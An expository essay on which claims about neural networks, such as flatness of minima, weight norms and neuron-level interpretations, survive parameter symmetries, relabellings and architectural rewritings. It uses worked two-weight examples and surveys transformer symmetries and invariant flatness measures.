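# Which claims about neural networks survive a change of parameterization

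## What a parameterization is and the ways it can change

A neural network is a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as an image or text in numerical form, through a series of layers to produce an output. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result; each entry is a neuron. The vectors passed between layers, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights are the same for every input. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Training usually ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss further.

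A neural network's architecture consists of its layers and their sizes. With the weights left open, an architecture defines a family of functions. A parameterization is a way of writing such a family with numbers, so that each setting of the weights picks out one function. Many settings usually give the same function, and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls the set of all of them the function's fiber. Researchers who study a trained network look at one setting from the fiber. They report that the minimum is flat, or that one neuron responds to a certain concept, and often conclude something about the function, for instance that it will generalize well. That conclusion follows only if the report also holds at the other settings in the fiber.

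### A network with two weights

The smallest useful case has one input, one neuron and two weights:

f(x) = b · ReLU(a · x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For x = 3, the neuron's activation is 3 when (a, b) = (1, 1) and 30 when (a, b) = (10, 0.1), but the output is 3 in both cases. For x = −2, both outputs are 0. The outputs agree for every x because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) whenever c is positive, so the factor of 10 passes through the ReLU and cancels against the 0.1. But the norm of the weights, √(a² + b²), goes from 1.41 to about 10, and the curvature of the loss also changes.

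Both settings lie on the curve of points (c, 1/c) with c > 0. The norm takes every value from 1.41 upwards along that curve, so "this function has small weights" describes a position on the curve rather than the function. Unless the function is zero everywhere, it determines the sign of a and the product of b with the absolute value of a. The settings (0, 5) and (3, 0) both give the zero function, but no rescaling turns one into the other.

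### Four kinds of change

A **symmetry** changes the weights within one architecture and leaves the output the same on every input. The step from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is a symmetry, and so is swapping two neurons of a hidden layer together with their incoming and outgoing weights. The orbit of a setting is the set of all settings that symmetries can reach from it.

A **relabelling of the parameter space** is easy to confuse with a symmetry, but *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes the two. A relabelling gives each point θ new coordinates ψ = φ(θ), where φ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. The loss in the new coordinates is L̂(ψ) = L(φ⁻¹(ψ)), and the network itself is unchanged. In the two-weight case, restricted to positive weights, we could use the coordinates p = ln a and q = ln b. The setting (1, 1)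 then becomes (0, 0), so its norm drops from 1.41 to zero even though the network is the same. Relabelling doesn't depend on the architecture and works even for a network with no symmetries. Practitioners do it routinely, for example with weight normalization, which stores a weight vector as a length and a direction.

Confusing relabellings with symmetries matters because they need different remedies. Kristiadi and colleagues trace the trouble with relabelling to an implicit metric. A metric is a rule that defines the lengths of small steps and the angles between them, and the default is Euclidean. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old. A small step v becomes Jv, and the metric G must become (J⁻¹)ᵀGJ⁻¹ for the step to keep its length. At (10, 0.1), a small step of size s in a is a step of s/10 in ln a, and the transformed metric multiplies the square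 of that step by 100, which gives s² again. Transforming the metric this way fixes the problem for any relabelling, but not for symmetries. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same space under the same metric, and their distances from the origin are 1.41 and 10. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work.

A **change of basis for activations** acts on the vectors between layers. If one layer outputs a vector h and the next multiplies it by W, then outputting Uh and multiplying by WU⁻¹ gives the same result for any invertible matrix U. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, call this representation covariance and distinguish it from redundancy in the weights. The two coincide when the weights on both sides can absorb U, which requires that there is no nonlinearity between them. With a layer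 of ReLU neurons in between, the weights can absorb only permutations and positive rescalings. This limit affects *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rotates the internal vectors of language models so that they compress better. The layer after the neurons can absorb one half of the rotation, but the other half remains as an extra multiplication. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard nondegeneracy assumptions, an invertible linear map plus a shift relates the final representations of any two models with equal behaviour.

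A **rewriting** keeps the function and changes the architecture. For example, ReLU(x) can be rewritten as ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(x), which takes two neurons, or as ReLU(ReLU(x)), which takes two layers. In a transformer, inserting a block that computes the identity keeps the predictions the same but adds internal branches and new directions in which the weights can move (Rosario Freytes, 2026, *Architecture Before the Formula*). Rewriting can therefore change any count of neurons, layers or components, though it can raise a count more freely than lower it. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that most ReLU architectures have a region of weight settings, with positive volume, whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can represent, however wide it is.

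### The exact symmetries of a transformer

Current language models use the transformer architecture, which splits text into tokens and represents each token by a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers alternate between multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately through a layer of neurons, and attention, which moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has a query, a key, a value and an output matrix, written Q, K, V and O. For token vectors x and y, written as rows, the head computes a score xQKᵀyᵀ, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors yVOᵀ. The head's output therefore depends on the four matrices only through the products QKᵀ and VOᵀ, so any change to the matrices that preserves both products leaves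 the output unchanged.

| Part | Change that leaves every output the same | What restricts or breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Reorder them, with their incoming and outgoing weights | Nothing, if all neurons use the same nonlinearity |
| Attention heads | Reorder them, with all four matrices | Grouped-query attention |
| ReLU neuron | Multiply incoming weights and bias by c > 0, divide outgoing weights by c | GELU in place of ReLU |
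| SwiGLU neuron | Multiply its "up" weights by c, divide its outgoing weights by c | The gate weights have to stay fixed |
| Query and key | Q → QS and K → K(S⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible S | Rotary positions, grouped-query attention |
| Value and output | V → VT and O → O(T⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible T | Grouped-query attention |
| Residual stream | Rotate it, with every matrix that reads or writes it | LayerNorm, scale weights not yet absorbed |

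The survey by Zhao and colleagues covers the permutations, the ReLU rescaling and the attention maps. François and Ravera allow only rotations between query and key because they apply the same matrix to both. If we instead apply a matrix to the query and its transposed inverse to the key, any invertible matrix cancels.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, sorts MLPs by which changes to their weights preserve the function. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, but scaling its input does not scale its output by the same factor. With GELU in the two-weight network, the input x = 1 gives 0.84 at (1, 1) and 1.00 at (10, 0.1), so the two settings give different functions. Only reordering the neurons still leaves the function unchanged. SwiGLU, which many recent models use, multiplies two paths entry by entry. The gate path goes through a nonlinearity, but the "up" path is linear,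 so multiplying the up path's weights by a factor and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor preserves the function.

Rotary position encoding rotates each pair of coordinates in a query or key by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a rate set for that pair. The query–key product becomes QRKᵀ, where the rotation matrix R depends on the distance between the tokens, so S cancels only if it commutes with every such R. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves one rotation and one scaling within each coordinate pair, which reduces the free parameters for a head of dimension 128 from 16,384 to 128. The older sinusoidal encoding preserves the full symmetry because it only adds a fixed vector to each input. *GaugeQuant* does not use the query–key rotations in rotary models, on the grounds that they offer too few parameters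 to help with compression.

Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The maps S and T must then be the same for the whole group, and heads can be reordered only within a group or by moving whole groups. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that, with both grouping and rotary encoding, a layer with G groups of head dimension D has GD free query–key numbers, compared with HD² for H ordinary heads. With 32 heads of dimension 128 in 8 groups, that is 1,024 instead of 524,288. The same layer has 8 × 16,384 = 131,072 free numbers between value and output, because rotary encoding does not affect those matrices. Almost all the continuous freedom in modern attention is therefore on the value–output side.

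Whether the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output depends on the normalization before each layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which rotation doesn't change, and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale weight, which ties the result to the axes. If these scale weights are first folded into the matrices that read the normalized vector and then set to one, any rotation of the stream leaves the output exactly unchanged, given matching changes to the weights. Every layer must use the same rotation because every layer adds its output to the same running vector, as van Nierop (2024) points out in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), but rotations that fix that direction still work. Tran and colleagues note that the model must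 be rewritten before all rotations work.

Van Nierop also counts the redundant dimensions. GPT-2, with 117 million weights, has 1,473,409 of them, or 1.3%, and a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model has 201 million, or 0.3%. The LLaMA figure is too high because that model uses rotary positions, which allow fewer query–key changes than the count assumes. Correcting for this gives about 118 million, or 0.2%. These shares are small, but the orbits are unbounded. For example, multiplying a head's value weights by a thousand and dividing its output weights by a thousand changes no prediction.

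### How complete the list is

A list of symmetries is complete if it connects every pair of parameter settings that compute the same function. For tanh networks, permutations and sign flips form a complete list under known conditions. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) cites proofs of completeness for sigmoid, tanh and certain polynomial nonlinearities, but only partial results for ReLU.

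Some changes to a ReLU network's weights preserve its function only at particular weight settings. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes two examples. A ReLU neuron that is never active on the input domain can have any outgoing weights, and two identical neurons can divide their outgoing weights between them in any way that keeps the sum. Because these changes depend on the current weights, a fixed list of function-preserving changes for the architecture would miss them.

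Grillo and Montúfar prove the most general theorem for ReLU networks. For every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two, there is a region of positive volume in parameter space where permutation and rescaling are the only redundancy. In that region, the number of independent directions in function space is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters and 10 such directions. They also construct regions of positive volume where extra redundancy persists even though no neuron can be removed. Neither result determines which kind of region a trained network will end up in. The survey cites experiments by Grigsby and colleagues in which hidden symmetries became rarer as layers got wider and more common as networks got deeper.

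The symmetries of a single attention layer are almost fully known. Tran and colleagues show that attention has no symmetries beyond those in the table, with or without rotary positions, provided the matrices have full rank and no two heads compute the same scores. Almost every weight setting meets these conditions. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove the local version of this result for grouped-query attention without rotary positions.

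In mid-2026, Tran and colleagues knew of no complete description of the weight changes that preserve a deep model's function across its layers. Nguyen and Montúfar give a condition under which the lists for single layers add up to a complete list for the network. The condition is that two networks compute the same function exactly when their corresponding layers do. A transformer with RMSNorm fails this condition, since rotating the residual stream changes what every layer computes but leaves the network's function unchanged. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, gets further by simplifying the model to a stack of single-head attention layers with no MLPs or residual connections. For almost all weights in this simplified model, the function determines every layer's score matrix in input coordinates and the combined value map. This is encouraging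 for attention, but production models have multiple heads, MLPs and residual connections, which the theorem does not cover.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, search for symmetries by training a small network to propose weight changes that preserve the output, and they find such changes in pretrained transformers. They say it is still an open question whether the known lists of symmetries are complete. The changes they find preserve the output only on a given batch of data. If the batch has k inputs and the hidden layer has more than k neurons, one neuron can change arbitrarily and k others can usually compensate through their outgoing weights. If we call two networks equal whenever they agree on a test set, we therefore accept far more pairs than the exact symmetries allow.

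Even an incomplete list of symmetries can show that a claim is not about the function alone, because one exact symmetry that changes the claim is enough. If no symmetry on the list changes the claim, an undiscovered one still might, so the list cannot prove that the claim is about the function.

### Three verdicts and a test

A quantity is **invariant** under a stated set of transformations if its value stays the same. It is **covariant** if its value changes by a known rule, so the transformation and the old value determine the new one exactly. It is **coordinate-dependent** if it takes different values for the same function and no rule can reconcile them without the original coordinates.

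In the two-weight network, rescaling by c leaves the product ab invariant. The neuron's activation is covariant because it grows by the factor c. For c = 10, "the activation exceeds 2 when x exceeds 2" becomes "the activation exceeds 20 when x exceeds 2". The gradient of the loss with respect to a is also covariant and shrinks by the same factor. The norm is coordinate-dependent because the old norm and c do not determine the new one. The settings (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.2) both have norm 1.41, but rescaling by 10 gives them norms of 10 and 14. For relabellings, the rules that Kristiadi and colleagues set out for steps, gradients and metrics make those objects covariant.

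A verdict always refers to a set of transformations. Reordering neurons leaves the norm alone, so under permutations the same quantity is invariant.

The test for any claim has four steps:

1. Name the set of transformations, and with it the architecture.
2. Apply one that is far from doing nothing (c = 10 is better than c = 1.01), and check that the outputs agree. Algebra is the best check, because agreement on sample inputs also lets through changes that work only on those inputs.
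3. Recompute the claim at the new setting.
4. Compare the two results, after any translation that the transformation calls for.

The claim that the fifth coordinate of a head's query vector tracks sentence length is coordinate-dependent in a transformer without rotary positions, because S can mix that coordinate with every other. With rotary positions, S can mix it only with its partner in the pair, so the weaker claim that sentence length is readable from this pair of coordinates is invariant.

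A claim that fails the test may still be true of the stored weights, and the weights can matter too. Kim shows that two networks that compute the same function diverge once training resumes. But we can't infer the claim from the function, or draw conclusions about the function from the claim. Konda states the requirement formally: the function determines a property only if the property is constant on every fiber, the set of all weights that produce the same function. Konda applies this to safety arguments that infer a model's internal computation from behavioural tests. In one example, with three softmax attention layers and two tokens, the second layer makes the two token vectors identical, so the third layer's score matrix has no effect on the output. Even finding out whether that matrix is zero requires inspecting the weights, because no number of test inputs can reveal it.

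## The flat-minima argument and its counterexamples

A network generalizes if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. Large networks have enough weights to fit even random labels, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee this, and researchers have looked for a property of the trained weights that does. One candidate is flatness. A minimum is flat if the training loss rises slowly when the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises fast. The argument runs as follows:

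1. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly raise the training loss.
2. The test loss, plotted over the weights, looks like the training loss shifted slightly.
3. Stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps that lower the loss on a random batch of examples, tends to end at flat minima.
4. The test loss is therefore also low where training ends, and flatness explains why networks generalize.

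Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 is an intuition about data. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as treating the validation loss as a randomly perturbed copy of the training loss. Step 3 is an empirical claim about training.

### From description length to batch size

The argument dates from the mid-1990s. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reasoned that a sharp minimum requires precise weights, while at a flat one many weights need only a few bits, and that a network with a shorter description should overfit less. Their algorithm looks for the largest box around a minimum, with edges parallel to the weight axes, inside which the training error stays tolerable. They also had to assume that training on the sample leads to weights near ones that suit the full underlying relation.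 This "closeness assumption" is an early form of the shifted-loss idea.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested their method of searching for flat minima on a noisy classification task with 200 training points. They compared ten pairs of networks, training one network in each pair the ordinary way and the other with their method, from the same starting weights. The error rate was 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate with ordinary training, and 0.00 to 0.25 points above it with their method. The method also switched off all but one of the hidden neurons, so we can't credit the improvement to flatness alone. Their later journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space with nearly constant error.

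Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used the flat-minima argument to explain why large batches hurt accuracy. They trained six networks on image and speech data, with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, five times each. The large-batch networks fitted the training data about as well but scored 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower on the test set, and their minima were 9 to 223 times sharper. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, small batches gave a test accuracy of 89.2% and a sharpness of 8.7, while large batches gave 87.3% and 925.

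Their explanation is that the noisy gradients from small batches push the weights out of sharp basins. To support this, they switched from small to large batches partway through training. After enough small-batch epochs (passes through the data), the large-batch phase ended at a flat minimum with good accuracy. Another of their results fits less well. Training on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images closed the accuracy gap, with the large-batch version of the same network reaching 90.3% and the small-batch version 89.8%, but the large-batch version's sharpness only halved, to 469.

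### Three measures on one function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, sort the definitions of flatness into three kinds. We can compare them on the two-weight network f(x) = b · ReLU(a · x). With a single training example (input 1, target 1) and half the squared error as the loss, the loss for positive a is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, and all of these points give the same function.

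| Measure | Definition | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Size of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within ε of its value there | Infinite | Infinite |
| Curvature | Largest eigenvalue, or trace, of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst nearby loss | Largest rise in loss within distance r, divided by 1 + L (here r = 0.1) | 0.011 | 0.50 |

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Here its diagonal entries are b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1, which equals 1 on the curve. The determinant is then a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is the trace, a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss is constant. The other eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the second point is about 50 times sharper even though the network's outputs are the same at both.

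For a small radius r, the worst nearby loss is about λr²/(2(1 + L)), where λ is the largest eigenvalue, so this loss grows by about the same factor. Keskar and colleagues used a variant of this third measure that replaces the ball with a box extending ε(|w| + 1) to either side of each weight w. They searched the box approximately, once over all the weights and once within a random 100-dimensional slice.

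### What Dinh and colleagues proved

The two-weight example is a special case of their main construction. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, let θ₁ be all the weights into the layer and θ₂ all the weights out of it. The rescaling (θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α), with α > 0, leaves the function unchanged. Differentiating L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) shows that the rescaling divides the θ₁ part of the gradient by α, multiplies the θ₂ part by α, and changes the Hessian H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for every weight in θ₁ and α for every weight in θ₂. In the two-weight example, all four entries of H are 1 at (1, 1). With α = 10, the Hessian at (10, 0.1) therefore has diagonal entries of 0.01 and 100, and its off-diagonal entries are still 1.

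The Hessian H is covariant because H and α determine the new matrix exactly. On the curve ab = 1, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue equals the squared norm of the weights, so it depends on the coordinates just as the norm does.

The connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε has infinite volume whenever neither layer is zero. Some small box around the minimum lies inside this region. Multiplying the first layer's weights by α > 0 and dividing the second's by α gives a copy of the box with equally low loss, and the copies join up because α can change continuously. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, the copy's volume is α to the power n₁ − n₂ times the original. When n₁ and n₂ differ, some choice of α makes a single copy as large as we like. When they are equal, all copies have the same volume, and infinitely many fit without overlapping. In the two-weight case, the loss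 is below 0.005 in the strip 0.9 < ab < 1.1. The strip's area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area. Rescaling doesn't change this volume, but the volume can't distinguish between these minima because it is infinite for all of them.

Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. Some weight must have a positive second derivative γ. If that weight is in the first layer, setting α = 0.01 multiplies γ by 10,000, and if it is in the second layer, a large α has the same effect. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the rescaled γ, because γ is a diagonal entry of the Hessian. A minimum with a few steep directions might still count as flat, and Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply in only about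 5% of directions. For deeper networks, however, Dinh and colleagues can make many directions steep at once by dividing every weight matrix except the smallest by a factor β and multiplying the smallest by enough to compensate. If the Hessian has rank R and the smallest matrix has n weights, a large enough β makes at least R − n eigenvalues exceed any chosen bound.

The worst loss within distance r of a minimum depends on how the layers are scaled. If we shrink the first layer until its norm equals r and enlarge the second to match, the point where the first layer is zero lies within distance r. At that point the network gives the same output for every input, so the worst nearby loss is at least that of the best constant prediction. The full-space box that Keskar and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it extends at least ε from every weight, however small the weight is.

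These proofs concern ReLU-type networks, but the problem also arises in transformers with smoother nonlinearities. Multiplying an attention head's value matrix by a constant and dividing its output matrix by that constant leaves the function unchanged but changes the Hessian by the same rule.

If we can also change the coordinates of the whole parameter space, even the ranking of different functions by flatness becomes arbitrary. At a minimum of the loss, new coordinates turn the Hessian H into MᵀHM, where M holds the derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new. For example, in the coordinates ln a and ln b, the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues construct a change of coordinates that acts only inside a small ball around one minimum, so it can make that minimum flatter or sharper without affecting the others.

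Weight normalization has a similar effect in ordinary practice. It sets w = s · v/‖v‖, so multiplying v by α leaves w unchanged but divides the second derivatives with respect to v by α². Every minimum therefore has equivalents that are as sharp or as flat as we like when measured in v. Batch normalization, which standardizes a neuron's input across a batch, also cancels the scale of the incoming weights, and all six networks in the large-batch experiments used it. Keskar and colleagues report that small-batch training ended 3 to 10 times further from its starting point than large-batch training. If the small-batch weights were also larger, some of their measured flatness came from scale alone.

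### Which step fails

The rescaled minima satisfy step 1, so the argument must fail at another step. Suppose the test data have a target of 1.1 instead of 1, which makes the test loss ½(ab − 1.1)². The test loss is 0.005 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because both points give the same function. The nearest minimum of the test loss is 0.069 away from (1, 1) but only 0.01 away from (10, 0.1). The minimum shifts less between training and test loss where the curvature is larger, and the two effects cancel.

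To conclude in step 2 that the flatter of two minima generalizes better, we therefore have to assume that the shift is not only slight but also about equally large at both, in the coordinates where we measured the curvature. Rescaling shows that this assumption can't hold everywhere. It may still hold roughly among the minima that training finds, but that would be a fact about training and would need its own evidence. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) also stressed that measures of flatness have to take the scale of the weights into account.

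### Existence against typicality

The theorems show that flatness is not a property of a function, because the same function can be represented by both flat and sharp solutions. The claim "this function generalizes because it is flat" therefore can't be right as it stands. But the theorems prove only that sharp equivalents exist. Keskar and colleagues made a claim about the solutions that training typically finds in one fixed parameterization. Among those solutions, flatness can still correlate with generalization, even if every one has a sharp equivalent that training never visits. Dinh and colleagues accept the observed pattern and object to the inference from it.

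In the standard parameterization, rescaling can sharpen any minimum, but it can't flatten one indefinitely. On the curve ab = 1, for example, a² + b² is never below 2. The construction therefore yields sharp minima that generalize well, but it doesn't turn every function that generalizes badly into a flat minimum. To do that, Dinh and colleagues need a relabelling or something like weight normalization.

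They also could not show a similar problem for the random-slice version of sharpness. By this measure too, large-batch solutions were 12 to 84 times sharper in the experiments of Keskar and colleagues. The proof relies on a nearby point where a whole layer is zero, which a random slice will almost certainly miss, so this gap in the proof is only weak evidence that the measure is robust. Rescaling does affect slices in the two-weight network, where the curvature along the diagonal direction rises from 2 at (1, 1) to 51 at (10, 0.1).

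The most common reply to the counterexamples is that training would not reach such minima, and simple algebra supports this for plain gradient descent. With learning rate η, one step near a minimum multiplies the error ab − 1 by about 1 − η(a² + b²). For η = 0.1, this factor is 0.8 near (1, 1) and −9 near (10, 0.1), so gradient descent settles near (1, 1) but moves away from (10, 0.1). In general, it can't settle at a minimum where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/η.

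However, the limit depends on the optimizer. Čović and colleagues studied Muon, an optimizer that approximately orthogonalizes the update to each weight matrix. They trained a small network on part of CIFAR-10 and found that Muon stayed stable well above the corresponding threshold, even after they adjusted the Hessian for how Muon rescales its steps.

In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Zhang, Reid and colleagues rescaled a network partway through training. The network had two hidden layers and was trained on 500 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It reached zero training error at epoch 140, and they rescaled it with α = 5.9 at epoch 639. Sharpness jumped, then quickly fell as training continued. The steep gradients briefly pushed the network off zero training error before it returned to nearly the same function.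 The researchers conclude that rescaling leads to an "unnatural" region of parameter space. This supports the reply, though only for one small network.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, replies that rescaling also changes the size and direction of the gradient, yet nobody concludes that gradient descent is useless. The paper adds that practitioners keep the parameterization fixed, so the objection may have no practical effect. The point about gradients is correct, and it shows that a coordinate-dependent quantity can be useful. But gradient descent only has to reach a good solution, whereas flatness is supposed to explain why the solution is good. A better defence would be to show that flatness predicts generalization when the parameterization is fixed.

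### Tests in a fixed parameterization

Granziol ran such tests and found that flatness predicted generalization poorly. The reason is that once a network classifies its training data correctly, larger weights make it more confident, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls towards zero along with its curvature. With a single weight w and the loss ln(1 + e^(−w)), the second derivative is 0.105 at w = 2 and 0.000045 at w = 10, although the classifier makes the same decision at both. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights and usually improves generalization, should therefore make minima sharper.

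In Granziol's experiments, accuracy and sharpness rose together. For logistic regression on MNIST with three strengths of regularization, validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94.00% and 94.08%, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose from 12.3 to 14.2 and 15.8. On CIFAR-100, regularization raised the accuracy of a 164-layer residual network from 73.1% to 77.4%. It also made the Hessian 60 times larger in Frobenius norm (the root of the summed squares of the entries). With regularization, a wide residual network gained more than 5 points, and its largest eigenvalue was almost 30 times higher. The Gadam optimizer also beat stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-100 and ended at a minimum almost 40 times sharper.

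The large ratios need some caution because they come from networks with batch normalization, where making the weights ten times smaller leaves the function unchanged but makes the curvature a hundred times larger. Regularization can therefore raise sharpness just by shrinking the weights. The logistic regression has no batch normalization, and its largest eigenvalue rose by only 29%, but the flat-minima argument implies that it should have fallen. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports large-scale experiments in which regularized networks often had sharper minima, sometimes together with better generalization. This happened even with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat minima.

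Zhang and colleagues varied how well networks generalized by adding wrongly labelled images to the training set. They used two binary image tasks, digits 0–4 against 5–9 in MNIST with 500 training images and cars against cats in CIFAR-10 with 5,000, and added between zero wrongly labelled images and as many as there were original images. The networks still learned the correctly labelled images perfectly, but the more wrong labels they had to fit, the worse they did on test data. With plain stochastic gradient descent, flatter networks tended to generalize better, with a lot of scatter. With Adam or Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat regions, test accuracy stayed much the same, but the correlation between flatness and generalization broke down in the small network. Switching to Adam weakened the correlation less in a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

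They also measured flatness while training continued past zero error. The network's classifications stopped changing, but sharpness kept falling because the cross-entropy loss did. A flatness value therefore depends on how long training ran. They also cite *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) and other work for the claim that a change of learning rate can compensate for a change of batch size, which complicates the original large-batch evidence.

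In 2026, Čović and colleagues repeated the test on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with tuned hyperparameters and 64 runs per optimizer. At a fixed learning rate, the correlation between the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the generalization gap (training minus validation accuracy) ranged from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for stochastic gradient descent. Sharpness varied a lot between optimizers without matching changes in the gap. When the learning rate decayed over training, they did not find the predicted correlation. This matters because people would choose the decaying schedule, which raised validation accuracy from 80% to 92% for stochastic gradient descent and from 90% to 94% for Muon.

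The correlation between flatness and generalization can also change sign depending on how researchers obtain the minima, even with the same architecture and the same way of measuring flatness. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on small and large portions of the same dataset and compared them all on the training loss of the small portion. They estimated the volume of each network's basin, the region where this loss stayed below 0.1, by moving the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on more data had much smaller basins and much better test accuracy. Training on the small portion never found these minima, which Fan and colleagues attribute to their small volume. Unlike the rescaled minima of Dinh and colleagues, these minima compute different functions from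 the flat minimum that training does find. But when Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images instead of correctly labelled ones, the networks again had smaller basins but did worse on test data.

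## Flatness measures built to be invariant

If rescaling makes a weight ten times smaller, the curvature with respect to that weight becomes a hundred times larger. The curvature multiplied by the square of the weight therefore stays the same. In the two-weight network with the loss L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², the second derivative with respect to a is b², so the product is a²b², which equals 1 at every minimum. At (10, 0.1), for example, it is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Several flatness measures rely on this cancellation, but they scale different groups of weights together, so they are invariant to different symmetries.

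### Curvature scaled by the weights

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, measure flatness one layer at a time. They multiply the largest eigenvalue, or the trace, of the Hessian with respect to a layer's weights by the squared norm of those weights. If a symmetry multiplies the layer's weights by λ, the squared norm is multiplied by λ² and the Hessian is divided by λ², so the product stays the same.

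Zhang and colleagues object that these measures are invariant only to rescaling whole layers. A network with two hidden neurons, f(x) = b₁ReLU(a₁x) + b₂ReLU(a₂x), confirms this. With the same training example as before, the trace measure for the first layer is (a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²), which equals 1 at a = (1, 1) and b = (½, ½). If we multiply a₁ by 10 and divide b₁ by 10, the function stays the same but the measure rises to 25.5.

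The later measure of Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, fixes most of this. Let w_s be the weights into neuron s of the chosen layer, and H_st the block of second derivatives with respect to w_s and w_t. Relative flatness is

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · Tr(H_st), summed over all pairs s, t

Despite the name, a high κ means a sharp minimum. For the first layer of the two-neuron network, κ is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)², which is 1 both before and after the rescaling. For the output layer, κ equals the earlier product and rises from 1 to 25.5, because the rescaled neuron supplies one of that layer's inputs. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence on the rescaling by dividing each of the layer's inputs by its spread over the training sample before computing κ.

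They also give a reason to expect κ to matter. If φ is the vector of features entering a layer with weights w, then w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ for any matrix A, so a shift in the features has the same effect as a shift in the weights. They prove that random feature shifts of relative size δ raise the training loss by about δ²κ/2m on average, where m is the number of features. This result applies to new data only if the training examples are representative and small changes to the features leave the correct label unchanged.

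Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021. It scales the shift in each weight by that weight's size. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) defines the worst-case version as the largest rise in loss over all shifts δ for which the vector of ratios δᵢ/|wᵢ| has norm at most ρ. The average-case version is the average rise in loss when each δᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. Near a minimum, this average is about ½ρ² Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. If a symmetry multiplies each weight by its own constant, the permitted shifts scale by the same constants and lead to the same losses. In the two-weight network, Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is 2a²b² = 2 all along the curve.

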